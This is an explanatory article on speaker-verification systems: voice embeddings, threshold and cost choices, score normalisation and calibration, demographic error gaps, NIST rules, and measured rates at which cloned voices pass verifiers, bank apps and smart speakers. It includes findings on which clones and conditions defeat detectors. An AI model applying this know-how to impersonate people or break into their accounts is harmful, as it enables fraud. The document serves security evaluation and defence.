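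| Trait | Possible answers | Guessing | One recording | Many recordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 2 | 55% | 99% | 99% |
| Age group | 3 | 71% | 76% | 83% |
| Accent | 29 | 39% | 64% | 75% |
| Profession | 6 | 42% | 53% | 60% |

Embeddings reveal gender almost completely, but a single recording reveals little more about age than guessing would. *Causally Disentangled Contrastive Learning for Multilingual Speaker Embeddings* (2026) describes the same order in earlier research, with gender easiest to predict, followed by accent and then age. Wang and colleagues could predict gender with more than 97% accuracy even from older embeddings, including i-vectors. The profession result may partly reflect where the recordings were made, since athletes and politicians tend to give interviews in different places. Rahman and colleagues also used nationality as a stand-in for accent.

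Together, the traits can narrow down who someone is. Among 72 speakers, 32% had a unique combination of predicted traits. That share would be much smaller in a bank's customer database, which has far more people.

Embeddings also carry a little information about health. In *HPP-Voice* (2025), a model used embeddings from a speaker identification network to predict moderate to severe sleep apnoea in men who had counted aloud for 30 seconds. Given one man with the condition and one without, it would assign the higher risk to the man with the condition about 64% of the time, compared with 57% for a model that used only demographic data. This is too weak to diagnose anyone, but an insurer with thousands of voiceprints might find it useful.

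The more direct risk is that a voiceprint can identify its owner elsewhere. Anyone with the matching encoder can compare a leaked voiceprint with recordings of named people, using the same comparison the verifier makes at login. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues raise this concern about medical recordings and treat a low EER as a sign that patients in a supposedly anonymous collection are easy to re-identify. A leak could also help someone imitate the voice, since the synthesiser built by Jia and colleagues needs only text and an embedding.

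After a leak, an operator can train a new encoder from scratch and recompute every voiceprint, so the leaked ones no longer match anything in the system. The leaked voiceprints would still reveal the same traits to anyone who has the old encoder. If the enrolment audio also leaks, a new encoder doesn't help, because the recordings produce a valid voiceprint with any encoder. Deleting the audio after enrolment removes that danger, but then every user has to enrol again whenever the operator updates the encoder.

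## Setting the acceptance threshold

The scores of true users and impostors overlap, so every threshold lets in some impostors or turns away some true users, and usually does both. The operator has to decide how many errors of each kind to tolerate.

### From scores to error rates

Suppose a service tests its verifier on people whose identities it knows. Impostors' scores average 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.10, true users' scores average 0.635 with a standard deviation of 0.16, and both are normally distributed. The table gives the share of impostors' scores above each threshold and the share of true users' scores below it.

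| Threshold | False accept rate | False reject rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 16% | 0.3% |
| 0.306 | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 0.41 | 0.1% | 8.0% |
| 0.50 | 0.003% | 20% |

Plotted against the threshold, the two rates form curves that cross at 0.306, so the EER is 2%.

The EER can be used to compare encoders whose scores are on different scales, but it describes only one point on the curves. If the true users' scores had the same spread as the impostors' and the EER were still 2%, a false accept rate of 0.1% would come with a false reject rate of about 15%, not 8%. In most services, users need one kind of error to be rarer than the other, and Chouchane, Busch and colleagues (2024), in *A Comparison of Differential Performance Metrics*, point out that the EER is unsuitable for judging any such system.

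### The cost of each mistake

The usual way to weigh the two errors is the detection cost function, which gives the average cost per attempt at a threshold $\theta$:

$$C(\theta) = C_{FR}\,P_{true}\,\text{FRR}(\theta) + C_{FA}\,(1 - P_{true})\,\text{FAR}(\theta)$$

Here $C_{FR}$ and $C_{FA}$ are the costs of one false reject and one false accept, $P_{true}$ is the share of attempts made by true users, and FRR and FAR are the false reject and false accept rates.

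If a bank receives a million calls and 0.1% are from impostors, 1,000 calls come from impostors and 999,000 from true users. The table compares the EER threshold of 0.306 with the stricter threshold of 0.41, and gives costs as multiples of the cost of one false reject.

| | Threshold 0.306 | Threshold 0.41 |
|---|---|---|
| Impostors accepted | 20 | 1 |
| True users refused | 19,980 | 79,920 |
| Total cost if a false accept costs 100 | 21,980 | 80,020 |
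| Total cost if a false accept costs 10,000 | 219,980 | 89,920 |

The stricter of the two thresholds is better once a false accept is more than about 3,155 times as harmful as a false reject, but neither is the best available. With these bell curves, the best threshold is about 0.25 if a false accept is 100 times as harmful and about 0.38 if it is 10,000 times as harmful, so the EER threshold is wrong in both cases.

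At the EER threshold, the bank also refuses 980 impostors, so fewer than 5% of the callers it refuses are impostors. It can't treat a failed voice check as proof of fraud, and it needs another way for refused customers to identify themselves.

Research papers often report minDCF, the lowest value of this cost over all thresholds, but usually for a very different situation. In its 2024 evaluation, NIST gave both errors the same cost and assumed that the target speaker was present in only 1% of trials, or 0.5% in a second calculation. It then divided the result by the cost of refusing everyone, which gives

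$$C_{norm}(\theta) = \text{FRR}(\theta) + \beta\,\text{FAR}(\theta), \qquad \beta = \frac{C_{FA}}{C_{FR}} \times \frac{1 - P_{true}}{P_{true}}$$

With a target share of 1%, β is 99. The EER threshold then has a cost of 0.02 + 99 × 0.02 = 2.0, twice the cost of refusing everyone, while the threshold of 0.41 has a cost of only 0.18. These assumptions suit a search for one voice among many recordings. TidyVoice's *Evaluation Plan* for a 2026 verification challenge also uses equal costs and a target share of 1%. Nearly all of a bank's callers are honest, so a bank has to recalculate the cost with its own figures.

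### Repeated attempts

Most services let people try again. If attempts were independent, an impostor with $n$ attempts at a false accept rate of $p$ would get in with probability $1 - (1-p)^n$. With a false accept rate of 2%, allowing three attempts instead of one would let in about 59 of every 1,000 impostors instead of 20.

Second attempts help true users too. At the threshold of 0.41, a true user would fail both attempts only 0.64% of the time (0.08 × 0.08), and an impostor would get in on one of two attempts 0.2% of the time. Both rates are lower than those for a single attempt at the EER threshold, which is a reason to combine a strict threshold with a second attempt.

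In practice, scores from repeated attempts by the same person are correlated. An impostor who sounds like the user will score fairly high every time, and a user with a cold will score low every time. In the extreme case, each person either always passes or always fails, so trying again changes nothing. Impostors can also spread their attempts over many accounts. At a false accept rate of 0.1%, someone who tries 100 unrelated accounts once each has about a 9.5% chance of getting into at least one.

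### Whether training supplies a threshold

Training with the 2015 end-to-end loss also produces a threshold, at a cosine of −b/w. This threshold reflects the mix of matching and non-matching pairs in the training data, so a bank that weighs false acceptances and false rejections differently would still have to adjust it. Heigold and colleagues also suggest that training with one threshold for all speakers makes the network's scores comparable across noise conditions.

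The softmax form of GE2E gives no acceptance threshold, because b cancels out of the loss and stays at its starting value of −5. Only changes in w can then alter the ratio −b/w, which is 0.5 at the start, when w is 10, and would fall to 0.25 if w grew to 20. The ratio therefore can't be used to find where the scores of true users and impostors overlap.

In the contrast form, b stays in the loss, inside the logistic function σ. Setting the derivative of the loss with respect to b to zero gives

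$$\sum \sigma'(S_{own}) = \sum \sigma'(S_{rival})$$

where $S_{own}$ is an utterance's score with its own speaker, $S_{rival}$ is its score with the most similar other speaker in the batch, and the sums run over all utterances. The slope σ′ is largest at a score of zero and falls off equally on both sides, so training tends to place −b/w roughly midway between the two sets of scores. But $S_{rival}$ comes from the closest of 63 other speakers, and most impostors sound less similar than that. The ratio would also assume voiceprints averaged from nine or ten recordings. Wan and colleagues do not propose it as a threshold.

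Developers who train with GE2E therefore set the threshold on held-out recordings, from people who were not in the training data. These recordings should resemble the service's real calls, and each test voiceprint should average as many recordings as a user will supply. *VIPBench*, which compares encoders with human judgements of voice identity, sets each encoder's cutoff on some speakers and tests it on others. With its cutoff, Resemblyzer agreed with the majority of listeners on 79% of pairs (*VIPBench* (2026)). This figure measures agreement about how voices sound, so the cutoff may not suit a login.

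Very low false accept rates are hard to measure. At a rate of 0.1%, a test with 3,000 impostor attempts produces about three errors, too few for a reliable estimate. Developers can get more attempts by comparing each speaker's recording with every other speaker's. A hundred speakers with one recording each give 4,950 pairs, but each speaker appears in 99 of them, so one person who sounds like many others can cause most of the false accepts.

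In *Identities, Not Pairs*, Khazem (2026) measured this effect with images of things such as products, birds and landmarks. Systems compare image embeddings in the same way as voice embeddings. Thresholds based on all pairs produced up to 2.87 times the intended false accept rate. Even with a standard 95% safety margin, the true rate exceeded the target in up to 55% of trial runs, instead of 5%. The size of the error may differ for voices, but speaker pairs overlap in the same way.

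### Score normalisation

Some voiceprints score fairly high against almost any voice, so the same threshold is easier to pass for some accounts than for others. Score normalisation corrects for this by comparing each score with that voiceprint's scores against a cohort, a fixed collection of other people's recordings.

Suppose Anna's voiceprint averages 0.10 against the cohort and Ben's averages 0.25, both with a standard deviation of 0.10. A login attempt that scores 0.45 is 3.5 standard deviations above average for Anna but only 2 for Ben. Z-norm uses these distances as the scores. T-norm does the same for the login recording, which helps when noise shifts all of that recording's scores. S-norm averages the two results, and AS-norm (adaptive S-norm) does so using only the most similar cohort members:

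$$s' = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{s - \mu_e}{\sigma_e} + \frac{s - \mu_t}{\sigma_t}\right)$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the cohort scores for the enrolment voiceprint ($e$) and the test recording ($t$).

Li and Lee (2026), in *A Unified Uncertainty-Aware Back-End for Speaker Verification*, applied AS-norm with the 100 most similar cohort speakers. On VoxCeleb1-O, AS-norm lowered the EER from 0.94% to 0.84% for an ECAPA-TDNN encoder and from 0.90% to 0.89% for a ResNet encoder. But minDCF, calculated with a target share of 1%, rose from 0.100 to 0.111 for ECAPA-TDNN and from 0.070 to 0.079 for ResNet. On VoxCeleb1-H, a harder test in which impostors share the user's sex and nationality, AS-norm improved both measures for both encoders. A lower EER doesn't guarantee an improvement at the threshold a service will use, so a developer should check normalisation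 at that threshold.

The cohort also has to resemble the service's recordings. *Using the enrollment gallery as evidence* (2026) tested normalisation on the related task of identifying which enrolled speaker is talking. At a false accept rate of 1%, Z-norm, T-norm and S-norm each raised the share of correct detections by about four percentage points on the developers' own recordings. On synthetic recordings that sounded unlike the cohort, normalisation only added noise to the scores.

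### Calibration

Calibration converts a score into a log-likelihood ratio, which measures how much more likely the score is for a true user than for an impostor:

$$\text{LLR}(s) = \log \frac{P(s \mid \text{true user})}{P(s \mid \text{impostor})}$$

The common method is logistic regression, which uses scores from held-out recordings to fit the line LLR = as + c, where s is the score and LLR is the log-likelihood ratio. The 2015 loss included a line of the same form, whose slope and intercept were learned during training.

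Once scores are calibrated, the threshold that minimises expected cost is log β for any combination of costs. In the bank example, β is about 0.1 if a false accept costs 100 times as much as a false reject, so the threshold is −2.3. If a false accept costs 10,000 times as much, β is about 10 and the threshold is 2.3. In the bell-curve example, these thresholds correspond to raw scores of about 0.25 and 0.38. The bank can therefore reset the threshold when its cost estimates change, without collecting new recordings. NIST applies the log β threshold to the scores that developers submit, so a poorly calibrated system has a higher cost even if it ranks the trials well.

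A straight-line conversion leaves the order of the scores unchanged, so it can't improve the EER. Li and Lee used a version that also includes the duration of each recording, the magnitude of each embedding vector and the average cohort scores. It can adjust scores when a recording seems unreliable, and it lowered the EER on VoxCeleb1-O further, to 0.77% for ECAPA-TDNN and 0.78% for ResNet.

### Why a threshold drifts

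A threshold is reliable only while the service's recordings resemble those used to choose it. In *On the influence of language similarity in non-target speaker verification trials*, Reuter and Jessen (2025) used an ECAPA-TDNN encoder trained mainly on English to compare recordings of different people speaking the same language. The figures are average cosine similarities for female speakers.

| Language | Average score between different speakers |
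|---|---|
| English | 0.121 |
| Russian | 0.293 |
| Korean | 0.338 |
| Mandarin | 0.392 |
| Thai | 0.398 |

With a threshold of 0.4, the system would rarely accept one English speaker as another, but it would do so for roughly half of the Thai pairs. The English recordings came from a different collection, which may explain a little of the gap. Comparisons between speakers of different languages scored much lower, averaging 0.087 between English and Thai. An impostor who speaks the user's language may therefore have a large advantage over one who does not.

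Recording conditions also affect true users' scores. Stan found lower similarity between home recordings, which would cause more false rejects at a fixed threshold. The balance between false accepts and false rejects shifted even when Tayebi Arasteh carried a threshold of 0.42 over from one collection of audiobooks to another.

The user's emotional state also affects error rates. Kamel, Dutta and colleagues (2026) report in *InterBias-SV* an average EER of 8.3% when actors spoke neutrally in both enrolment and test, and 25.6% when they enrolled neutrally but spoke fearfully in the test. With fearful speech in both, it was 19.1%. These averages cover 12 encoder set-ups, five of which had not been trained to distinguish speakers, so a good verifier would probably make fewer errors. Still, a customer who phones in a panic about a stolen card may be harder to verify than one checking a balance.

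### Unequal error rates at one threshold

Services commonly apply one threshold to all users, but score distributions differ between groups, so the same threshold can produce different error rates. Reporting a separate EER for each group can hide this difference, because each EER uses that group's own threshold. Users are affected by their group's error rates at the threshold the service applies.

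In *Fair-Gate*, Qu, Todisco and colleagues (2026) trained an encoder to reduce differences between male and female speakers. At a shared threshold on VoxCeleb1-H, one error rate was still 3.80% for men and 4.49% for women, while the other was about 1% for both. Their table labels the higher rates as false accepts, but according to the text they set the threshold to give a false accept rate of 1%, so the labels may be swapped.

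Chouchane and colleagues found larger differences between nationalities. They tested five encoders on nine groups, setting each encoder's threshold where the two error rates were equal for all groups combined. The table shows results for six of the groups with the most accurate encoder, which had an overall EER of 1.18%.

| Nationality | False accept rate | False reject rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ireland | 0.18% | 2.04% |
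| Germany | 0.59% | 2.81% |
| UK | 0.68% | 0.45% |
| USA | 1.22% | 1.04% |
| Italy | 1.95% | 2.58% |
| India | 2.31% | 0.09% |

The threshold was too low for the Indian speakers and too high for the Irish and German speakers. In the Indian group, the system hardly ever rejected a true user, but it accepted impostors about 13 times as often as in the Irish group. The Italian group had high rates of both errors, so moving the threshold could reduce one only by increasing the other.

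Each group had only eight speakers, so a few unusual voices could produce such differences. The German group had the highest false reject rate with all five encoders, but this is weak confirmation because every encoder was tested on the same eight people. Other studies disagree about which groups do worse. *As Biased as You Measure* (2024) describes two studies that used the same dataset, one of which found higher error rates for women and the other for men.

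*Study on the Fairness of Speaker Verification Systems on Underrepresented Accents* (Estevez and Ferrer, 2022) compared English accents, with 17 to 19 male speakers per group. At the same threshold, the false accept rate was 8.63% for speakers with Indian accents, about ten times the rate for Americans. The encoder separated true users from impostors about equally well in all groups, but impostors with Indian accents scored higher than American impostors, so the main problem was calibration.

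They then used a more flexible version of the scoring model that compares the embeddings, and gave each nationality equal weight when training it. The false accept rate fell to 0.51% for Indian accents and 0.26% for American ones. False rejects for Indian accents rose from 5.58% to 10.8%, so part of the gain came from rejecting more true users. When they left Indian speakers out of the scoring model's training data, the improvement for that group disappeared.

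A separate threshold for each group could correct this kind of shift. *Bias in Automated Speaker Recognition* (2022) found that separate thresholds would probably help every subgroup tested on VoxCeleb1-H. But female Indian speakers had higher error rates than average at every threshold, so the encoder would need to improve for them. A service would also have to know each caller's group, and choosing a threshold by nationality or sex raises obvious objections.

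### NIST's requirements and its ban on voice

NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) set rules for how US government agencies verify people online. The final authentication volume, SP 800-63B-4, requires biometric systems to have a false match rate of 1 in 10,000 or better for all demographic groups, including those defined by sex and skin tone where these affect performance. A false match is a false accept in a single comparison. The false non-match rate should be below 5%. The earlier limit on false matches was 1 in 1,000, according to Biometric Update's *Biometric authentication accuracy bar rises assurance levels evolve in NIST guidance*.

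The system must also use one fixed threshold, because NIST considers it infeasible to change the threshold for each group. The limit therefore has to hold for the group with the most false matches. Even if testing produced no false matches, a developer would need about 30,000 independent impostor attempts per group to be 95% confident of meeting the limit. Chouchane and colleagues had 2,208 impostor pairs per group, from eight people.

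The verifier in the bell-curve example would need a threshold of about 0.47 to accept only 1 in 10,000 impostors, and it would then refuse about 15% of true users, three times the recommended maximum. Even an accurate voice system would not qualify, because the guidelines state that biometric comparison based on voice "SHALL NOT be used". This sentence appears in the rules on presentation attacks, such as playing a recording to the sensor, and NIST gives no separate reason for it there. The rules do not bind private banks.

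The biometric methods that NIST does allow, such as fingerprints and faces, can be used only with a physical device, and users must always have a non-biometric alternative. After five consecutive failures, NIST requires a delay of at least 30 seconds before each further attempt, and after 50 the system must disable the biometric check. Systems that can detect presentation attacks may allow twice as many failures in each case. If attempts were independent and each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, five would give an impostor about a 0.05% chance of getting in, and 50 would give about 0.5%.

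NIST specifies that developers measure the false match rate on "zero-effort" impostors, who do not try to imitate the user, and warns that the rate does not account for active impersonation. Ordinary false accept rates for voice have the same limit, because they come from tests with other people speaking in their own voices. In the bank example, the threshold of 0.41 stopped 999 of 1,000 such impostors. Synthetic speech of the account holders would produce a different distribution of scores, so the bank's 0.1% false accept rate does not indicate how many of those calls would pass. Some newer cost functions therefore have a separate term for fake speech.

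## How verifiers score synthetic speech

Two main kinds of system generate speech that sounds like a particular person, often called a clone. A text-to-speech system turns written words into speech in that person's voice. A voice conversion system changes the voice in a recording of somebody else while keeping the words. A voice authentication service needs to know its synthetic accept rate, the share of synthetic samples of a user that its verifier accepts as that user. In some tests this rate was thousands of times the false accept rate for ordinary impostors.

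### Why a verifier can accept a clone

Every recording in a GE2E training batch comes from a real person, and no part of the loss depends on whether a recording is live or generated. Other speaker verification losses don't depend on this either. According to *Audio Avatar Fingerprinting* (2026), developers typically train verification models on real speech alone and do not design them to detect synthetic speech. A good clone of Anna's voice has the traits that the encoder learned to measure, so its embedding is close to hers.

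Training may make the encoder less sensitive to signs of synthesis. One person's training recordings often come from different rooms and microphones, and the loss trains the encoder to ignore those differences. The encoder may also ignore a faint buzz left by a synthesiser.

The earlier bell-curve example of setting a threshold can show the effect on error rates. Suppose that clones score 0.55 on average, a little below the true users' average of 0.635, with the same spread.

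| Threshold | Ordinary impostors accepted | True users refused | Clones accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.306 | 2.0% | 2.0% | 94% |
| 0.41 | 0.1% | 8.0% | 81% |
| 0.50 | 0.003% | 20% | 62% |
| 0.92 | almost none | 96% | 1% |

The threshold of 0.41 stops nearly all ordinary impostors but only about one clone in five. To stop 99% of the clones, the operator would have to refuse nearly every true user. Raising the threshold works against ordinary impostors because most of them score far below true users, which is not the case for the clones.

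Cloned speech also succeeds without any knowledge of the verifier. Kamel, Sood and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems*, contrast it with adversarial perturbations, small changes to a recording that are calculated to mislead a model. Perturbations work when the attacker has full access to the model, but they often fail once the audio is played through a loudspeaker.

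### Google's 2018 synthesis system

The speech synthesiser that Jia and colleagues built at Google, now usually called SV2TTS, uses a GE2E encoder to set the voice. Its three networks are trained separately. The encoder turns a few seconds of reference speech into an embedding, a second network produces a spectrogram from the embedding and the text, and a third turns the spectrogram into audio. One of the researchers' aims was to help people who had lost their voices speak naturally again, but they warned that others could use it to impersonate someone without consent.

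Listeners rated the results from 1 to 5. The table gives the average ratings for speakers who were not in the synthesiser's training data. VCTK contains sentences read mostly by British speakers, and LibriSpeech contains audiobooks read mostly by Americans.

| What listeners rated | VCTK | LibriSpeech |
|---|---|---|
| Naturalness of real speech | 4.49 | 4.42 |
| Naturalness of synthetic speech | 4.20 | 4.12 |
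| Similarity of two real recordings of one person | 4.67 | 4.33 |
| Similarity of a clone to the real person | 3.28 | 3.03 |
| Similarity of two different people of the same gender | 2.25 | 1.83 |

The synthetic speech sounded almost as natural as real speech. In similarity to the real speaker, the clones scored about halfway between that speaker's own speech and the speech of a different person of the same gender. They fell short partly because the encoder had been trained only on North American speech, so clones of the VCTK speakers sometimes had the wrong accent.

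Jia and colleagues then tested the clones with a speaker verifier. They trained a new encoder with the same design on different data, from 113,000 speakers, so that the results would not depend on the encoder used to make the clones. They enrolled 21 real people and scored 100 synthetic clips of each one against all 21 voiceprints. Accepting a clone as the person it imitates counts as correct here, so a low EER means that the clones match the right people.

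| Speech tested | EER on VCTK | EER on LibriSpeech |
|---|---|---|
| Real recordings | 1.53% | 0.93% |
| Clones, synthesiser trained on 1,200 LibriSpeech speakers | 6.26% | 5.08% |
| Clones, synthesiser trained on 98 VCTK speakers | 10.46% | 29.19% |

An EER of 5.08% means that about 95% of the clones passed as the person they imitated, at the threshold where 5.08% of the comparisons with other people's voiceprints also passed. That threshold was calculated from the clones' own scores. A threshold set on real speech would probably be higher and stop more clones, but the paper does not give results for such a threshold.

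In a final test, Jia and colleagues enrolled ten real LibriSpeech speakers and synthetic versions of the same ten as additional speakers. The verifier distinguished the 20 voices with an EER of 2.86%. Synthetic speech generally had a cosine similarity above 0.6 with the real person's speech, but above 0.7 with other synthetic speech of that person. They concluded that their system could not imitate a speaker well enough for the synthetic voice to be confused with the real one.

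That conclusion does not apply to a login check, which has no voiceprint made from clones. Suppose a clone of Anna's voice scores 0.65 against her voiceprint and 0.75 against a voiceprint made from other clones of her. Comparing the two scores shows that the recording matches the clones better. A bank has only the first score, so with a threshold of 0.41 it accepts the call.

The test does show that the embeddings contain some trace of synthesis, which a single cosine score does not use. *Audio Avatar Fingerprinting* explores whether verification models could help detect fake speech. These models have not been trained on the output of any particular generator, so they might work on speech from new generators.

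### The 2021 tests

Wenger, Bronckers and colleagues (2021), in *Hello, It's Me*, tested how often verifiers accept synthetic speech. They generated the speech with AutoVC, a voice conversion system, and a public version of SV2TTS. The verifiers included Resemblyzer, the free GE2E encoder, with its threshold set at the EER for real recordings of the target speakers, and Microsoft Azure's speaker recognition service, which sets its own threshold. The table shows synthetic accept rates for 20 speakers from each collection, with ten phrases per speaker.

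| Generator | Resemblyzer, VCTK | Resemblyzer, LibriSpeech | Azure, VCTK | Azure, LibriSpeech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SV2TTS | 50.5% | 100% | 29.5% | 21.5% |
| AutoVC | 8.0% | 0% | 14.5% | 0% |

They also tried Festvox, a toolkit that predates neural synthesis. Festvox speech had fooled Bob Spear, a verifier from the same period, in more than 90% of attempts. Resemblyzer never accepted Festvox speech, and Azure accepted 11.1% of the clips from one imitator and 2.0% from another. In 2021, the newer verifiers rejected most Festvox speech but were still vulnerable to neural synthesis.

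The Resemblyzer rates depend on a threshold that may have been somewhat arbitrary. Wenger and colleagues report 100% accuracy on real recordings of these speakers. If no impostors passed either, any threshold between the impostors' scores and the genuine speakers' scores gives an EER of zero, and the choice among those thresholds could have changed how many clones passed.

Azure's results varied widely between speakers. It accepted at least one of the ten SV2TTS clips for 62.5% of the speakers and none for the rest. If each clip had independently had about a 25% chance of being accepted, at least one would have passed for about 95% of the speakers. Repeated attempts with a clone are therefore correlated, like those of an ordinary impostor, and some voices seem much easier to imitate than others.

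Wenger and colleagues found that clones of women passed more often than clones of men. For the VCTK speakers, Resemblyzer accepted 61.8% of the SV2TTS clones of women and 43.3% of those of men, while Azure accepted 47.3% and 7.8%. Acceptance also varied with accent. In a third collection, with 50 speakers, Resemblyzer accepted all the clones of native English speakers and 65% of those of non-native speakers, while Azure accepted 15.0% and 7.5%. The researchers point out that synthesisers trained mostly on native speakers may fail to reproduce other accents.

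*From One Stolen Utterance*, a much larger study that Wang, Chen and colleagues presented at a security conference in 2025, found no clear gender difference. It compared clones of 4,672 men and 2,375 women. After adjustment for the generator and the verifier, clones of women passed 0.26 percentage points more often, with a margin of error from −0.45 to 0.97. The paper's introduction gives a difference of 3.2%, which this analysis does not support. The gap in 2021 may have come from the small number of speakers or from SV2TTS itself. Age had a slight effect, and clones of people in their seventies passed 5.6 percentage points less often than clones of teenagers.

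Wenger and colleagues also asked 14 volunteers to try clones of their own voices on their own accounts with WeChat, a messaging and payment app, and with Amazon's Alexa. Nine got into WeChat with at least one of six clips, although on average only 1.33 of the six worked. Alexa responded to 62% of the synthetic commands as it did to the real user, including requests for email and calendar entries. In a few further tests, Alexa also gave private information to a different real person, so some of the commands may have worked with almost any voice, and the 62% figure may overstate how well the clones matched.

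### Newer generators

Wang and colleagues provide the best recent evidence about a GE2E encoder, Resemblyzer. They cloned 7,182 speakers from public collections with three text-to-speech systems and two voice conversion systems, then tested the clones on Resemblyzer and three other verifiers. One text-to-speech system, a paid service, covered only about 500 of the speakers. Cloning was harder than in 2021 in one respect, because each clone was based on a single recording of less than 15 seconds.

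| Verifier | Training loss | Text-to-speech clones accepted | Voice conversion clones accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resemblyzer | GE2E | 74% to 86% | 4% and 48% |
| ECAPA-TDNN | AM-Softmax | 81% to 91% | 11% and 33% |
| ResNet | AM-Softmax | 80% to 97% | 12% and 39% |
| iFLYTEK, a commercial service | not public | 68% to 81% | 27% and 42% |

(The 48% is the average of the results for the separate collections. The paper's summary table has 50%, apparently a misprint.)

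All four verifiers accepted most of the text-to-speech clones. Differences between their acceptance rates are harder to interpret because the paper omits the thresholds of the three open-source verifiers. A lower rate could mean a better encoder or just a stricter threshold.

The rates also varied with the source of the recordings. Resemblyzer accepted 79% of one generator's clones of speakers from a large crowdsourced collection, but only 19% of the same generator's clones of Nigerian English speakers and 17% of its clones of ten American speakers recorded on phones in a quiet room. The low rate for the Nigerian speakers looks like the accent effect from 2021, but accent can't be the whole explanation because the rate for the American speakers was also low. An average over 7,000 speakers is therefore a poor predictor of the rate for one service's customers.

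Thirty listeners heard some of the same clones, each paired with a real recording, and judged whether the two came from one speaker. They said yes for 57% of the clones from one voice conversion system and 56% of those from one text-to-speech system. Resemblyzer accepted 4% of the clones from the first system and 86% from the second. The mismatch that Chen and colleagues found between verifiers and listeners on real voices therefore seems to extend to synthetic ones.

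Wang and colleagues also tested products in use, with 18 volunteers and two text-to-speech systems. A Chinese bank's app, which they do not name, accepted 45% of the clips from one system and 31% from the other. Within three attempts, more than two thirds of the volunteers' voices passed with one system and exactly two thirds with the other. The researchers did not try to get past the app's other security checks. WeChat accepted 30% and 24% of the clips. It had accepted about 22% in 2021, which suggests that four years of progress in speech synthesis made little difference there, though both test groups were small.

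Smart speakers were more vulnerable. Amazon's Echo accepted between 39% and 100% of the clips, depending on the generator and the request, and Alibaba's TmallGenie accepted between 94% and 100%. Some requests were for purchases. The researchers informed all four companies, and Amazon, Alibaba and the bank acknowledged the problem. Alibaba began working with the researchers on countermeasures, and the bank asked them to delay publication by six months.

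### Whether a shared loss explains the results

Wenger and colleagues suggest that SV2TTS did so well against Resemblyzer because both use encoders trained with the GE2E loss. If they were right, a service could gain some protection by choosing a verifier trained with another loss.

Sharing a loss with the verifier is clearly not enough to get synthetic speech accepted. AutoVC's speaker encoder also follows the GE2E work of Wan and colleagues, yet Resemblyzer accepted only 8% of AutoVC's clips on VCTK and none on LibriSpeech. A shared loss may still help a good generator, since AutoVC's conversions could have failed for other reasons.

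There is also a theoretical reason for doubt. Two encoders trained separately can give the same voice completely different vectors, which is why old voiceprints stop working after an encoder update. Guiding a synthesiser with one encoder therefore doesn't steer it towards the embedding that the other will compute. The two encoders do broadly agree on which voices are alike, but so do accurate encoders trained with other losses.

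A shared encoder would explain the result better than a shared loss would. Wenger and colleagues used "a well-known public implementation" of SV2TTS, whose encoder was trained on the same datasets as Resemblyzer's. If this was Real-Time Voice Cloning, whose models also work in Resemblyzer, the synthesiser may have used nearly the same embedding as the verifier.

The 2025 results fit this explanation. On the same two collections, Resemblyzer accepted newer clones no more often than those from the 2018 design.

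| Generators tested on Resemblyzer | VCTK | LibriSpeech |
|---|---|---|
| SV2TTS, tested in 2021 | 50.5% | 100% |
| Three text-to-speech systems, tested in 2025 | 21% to 72% | 77% to 89% |

SV2TTS performs about as well as newer systems despite its age, which suggests that something about Resemblyzer favours it. The comparison is rough, though, because the thresholds may differ and SV2TTS had more recordings of each speaker to work from.

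Even if SV2TTS had such an advantage, other clones can pass verification without it. Jia and colleagues tested their clones with a separately trained encoder, and the clones still usually matched the right person. Wang and colleagues tested two verifiers trained with an AM-Softmax loss, and both accepted at least as many text-to-speech clones as Resemblyzer did. Changing the training loss is therefore unlikely to protect a service if the new loss also trains the verifier only to separate real speakers.

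### A verifier with a very strict threshold

The 2021 results for Resemblyzer used a threshold at the EER, which is lenient for a bank, so they might exaggerate the danger. *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used a much stricter threshold, set to accept only 0.01% of ordinary impostors, the same as NIST's limit.

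The study's verifier is an ECAPA-TDNN network trained on VoxCeleb, not a GE2E model, so the results apply to GE2E encoders only by analogy. The researchers chose 50 Mandarin speakers and used 20 minutes of each person's real speech to train three open-source generators.

| Generator | Clones accepted | Average cosine with the real speaker |
|---|---|---|
| Text-to-speech system A | 82.7% | 0.679 |
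| Text-to-speech system B | 56.2% | 0.598 |
| Voice conversion system | 43.1% | 0.558 |

The paper does not give the threshold as a score, but it was probably between 0.56 and 0.60, because just over half of the clips with an average score of 0.598 passed, and just under half of those with an average of 0.558. Hong and colleagues say that two real recordings of the same person usually score 0.6 to 0.8. A threshold of 0.7 would stop many more clones, but it would also reject a large share of genuine users.

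The researchers do not report how many impostor attempts they used to set the false accept rate, or the verifier's false reject rate. The paper's abstract refers to commercial verification systems, but the researchers trained the verifier themselves. These weaknesses are unlikely to account for rates of 43% to 83%, since even a false accept rate ten times as high as intended would be only 0.1%.

Hong and colleagues also trained a spoofing detector, a separate model that judges whether speech is real or synthetic. Its EER was 0.83% on speech from the three generators used in its training, but rose to 24.84% on speech from eight other text-to-speech systems. At that error rate, a detector misses about a quarter of the fakes and flags about a quarter of the real recordings as fake.

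The second figure is uncertain because it comes from only 326 clips, 157 of them real. The detector did far better on two large English test sets, with EERs of 3.48% and 4.59%, although it had been trained on Mandarin. Hong and colleagues present these results as a test of a change in language, but the English sets also contain synthetic speech from outside the detector's training data, so an unfamiliar generator does not always cause such a steep drop in performance. They found that most of the failures involved recent, high-quality systems, whose speech lacks the flaws the detector had learned to detect.

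Fairly loud background noise also raised the EER on the familiar generators from 0.83% to 16.24%. Training the detector with artificially degraded recordings brought it down to 2.55%. Common audio compression formats such as MP3 made almost no difference.

### Journalists' tests of live services

Researchers can seldom test the voice checks of named banks, but a few journalists have tried clones of their own voices on their own accounts. In Vice's *How I Broke Into a Bank Account With an AI-Generated Voice* (2023), Joseph Cox described getting past Lloyds Bank's Voice ID system in the UK. He could then see his balance and a list of recent transactions and transfers, according to SC Magazine. Lloyds tells customers that they won't need to remember extra security information once they have set up Voice ID.

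In the same year, a Guardian Australia journalist used a clone of his voice to get into his account with Centrelink, the Australian government's welfare service. Cyber Daily's *Free voice AI can be used for Centrelink fraud* reports that Centrelink's voice verification software came from Nuance, which Microsoft owns, and that the Australian Taxation Office used it too. Callers also needed some other identifying information. But a matching voice replaced both the PIN and the security questions, according to Australian Government Architecture, a government website about public-sector technology.

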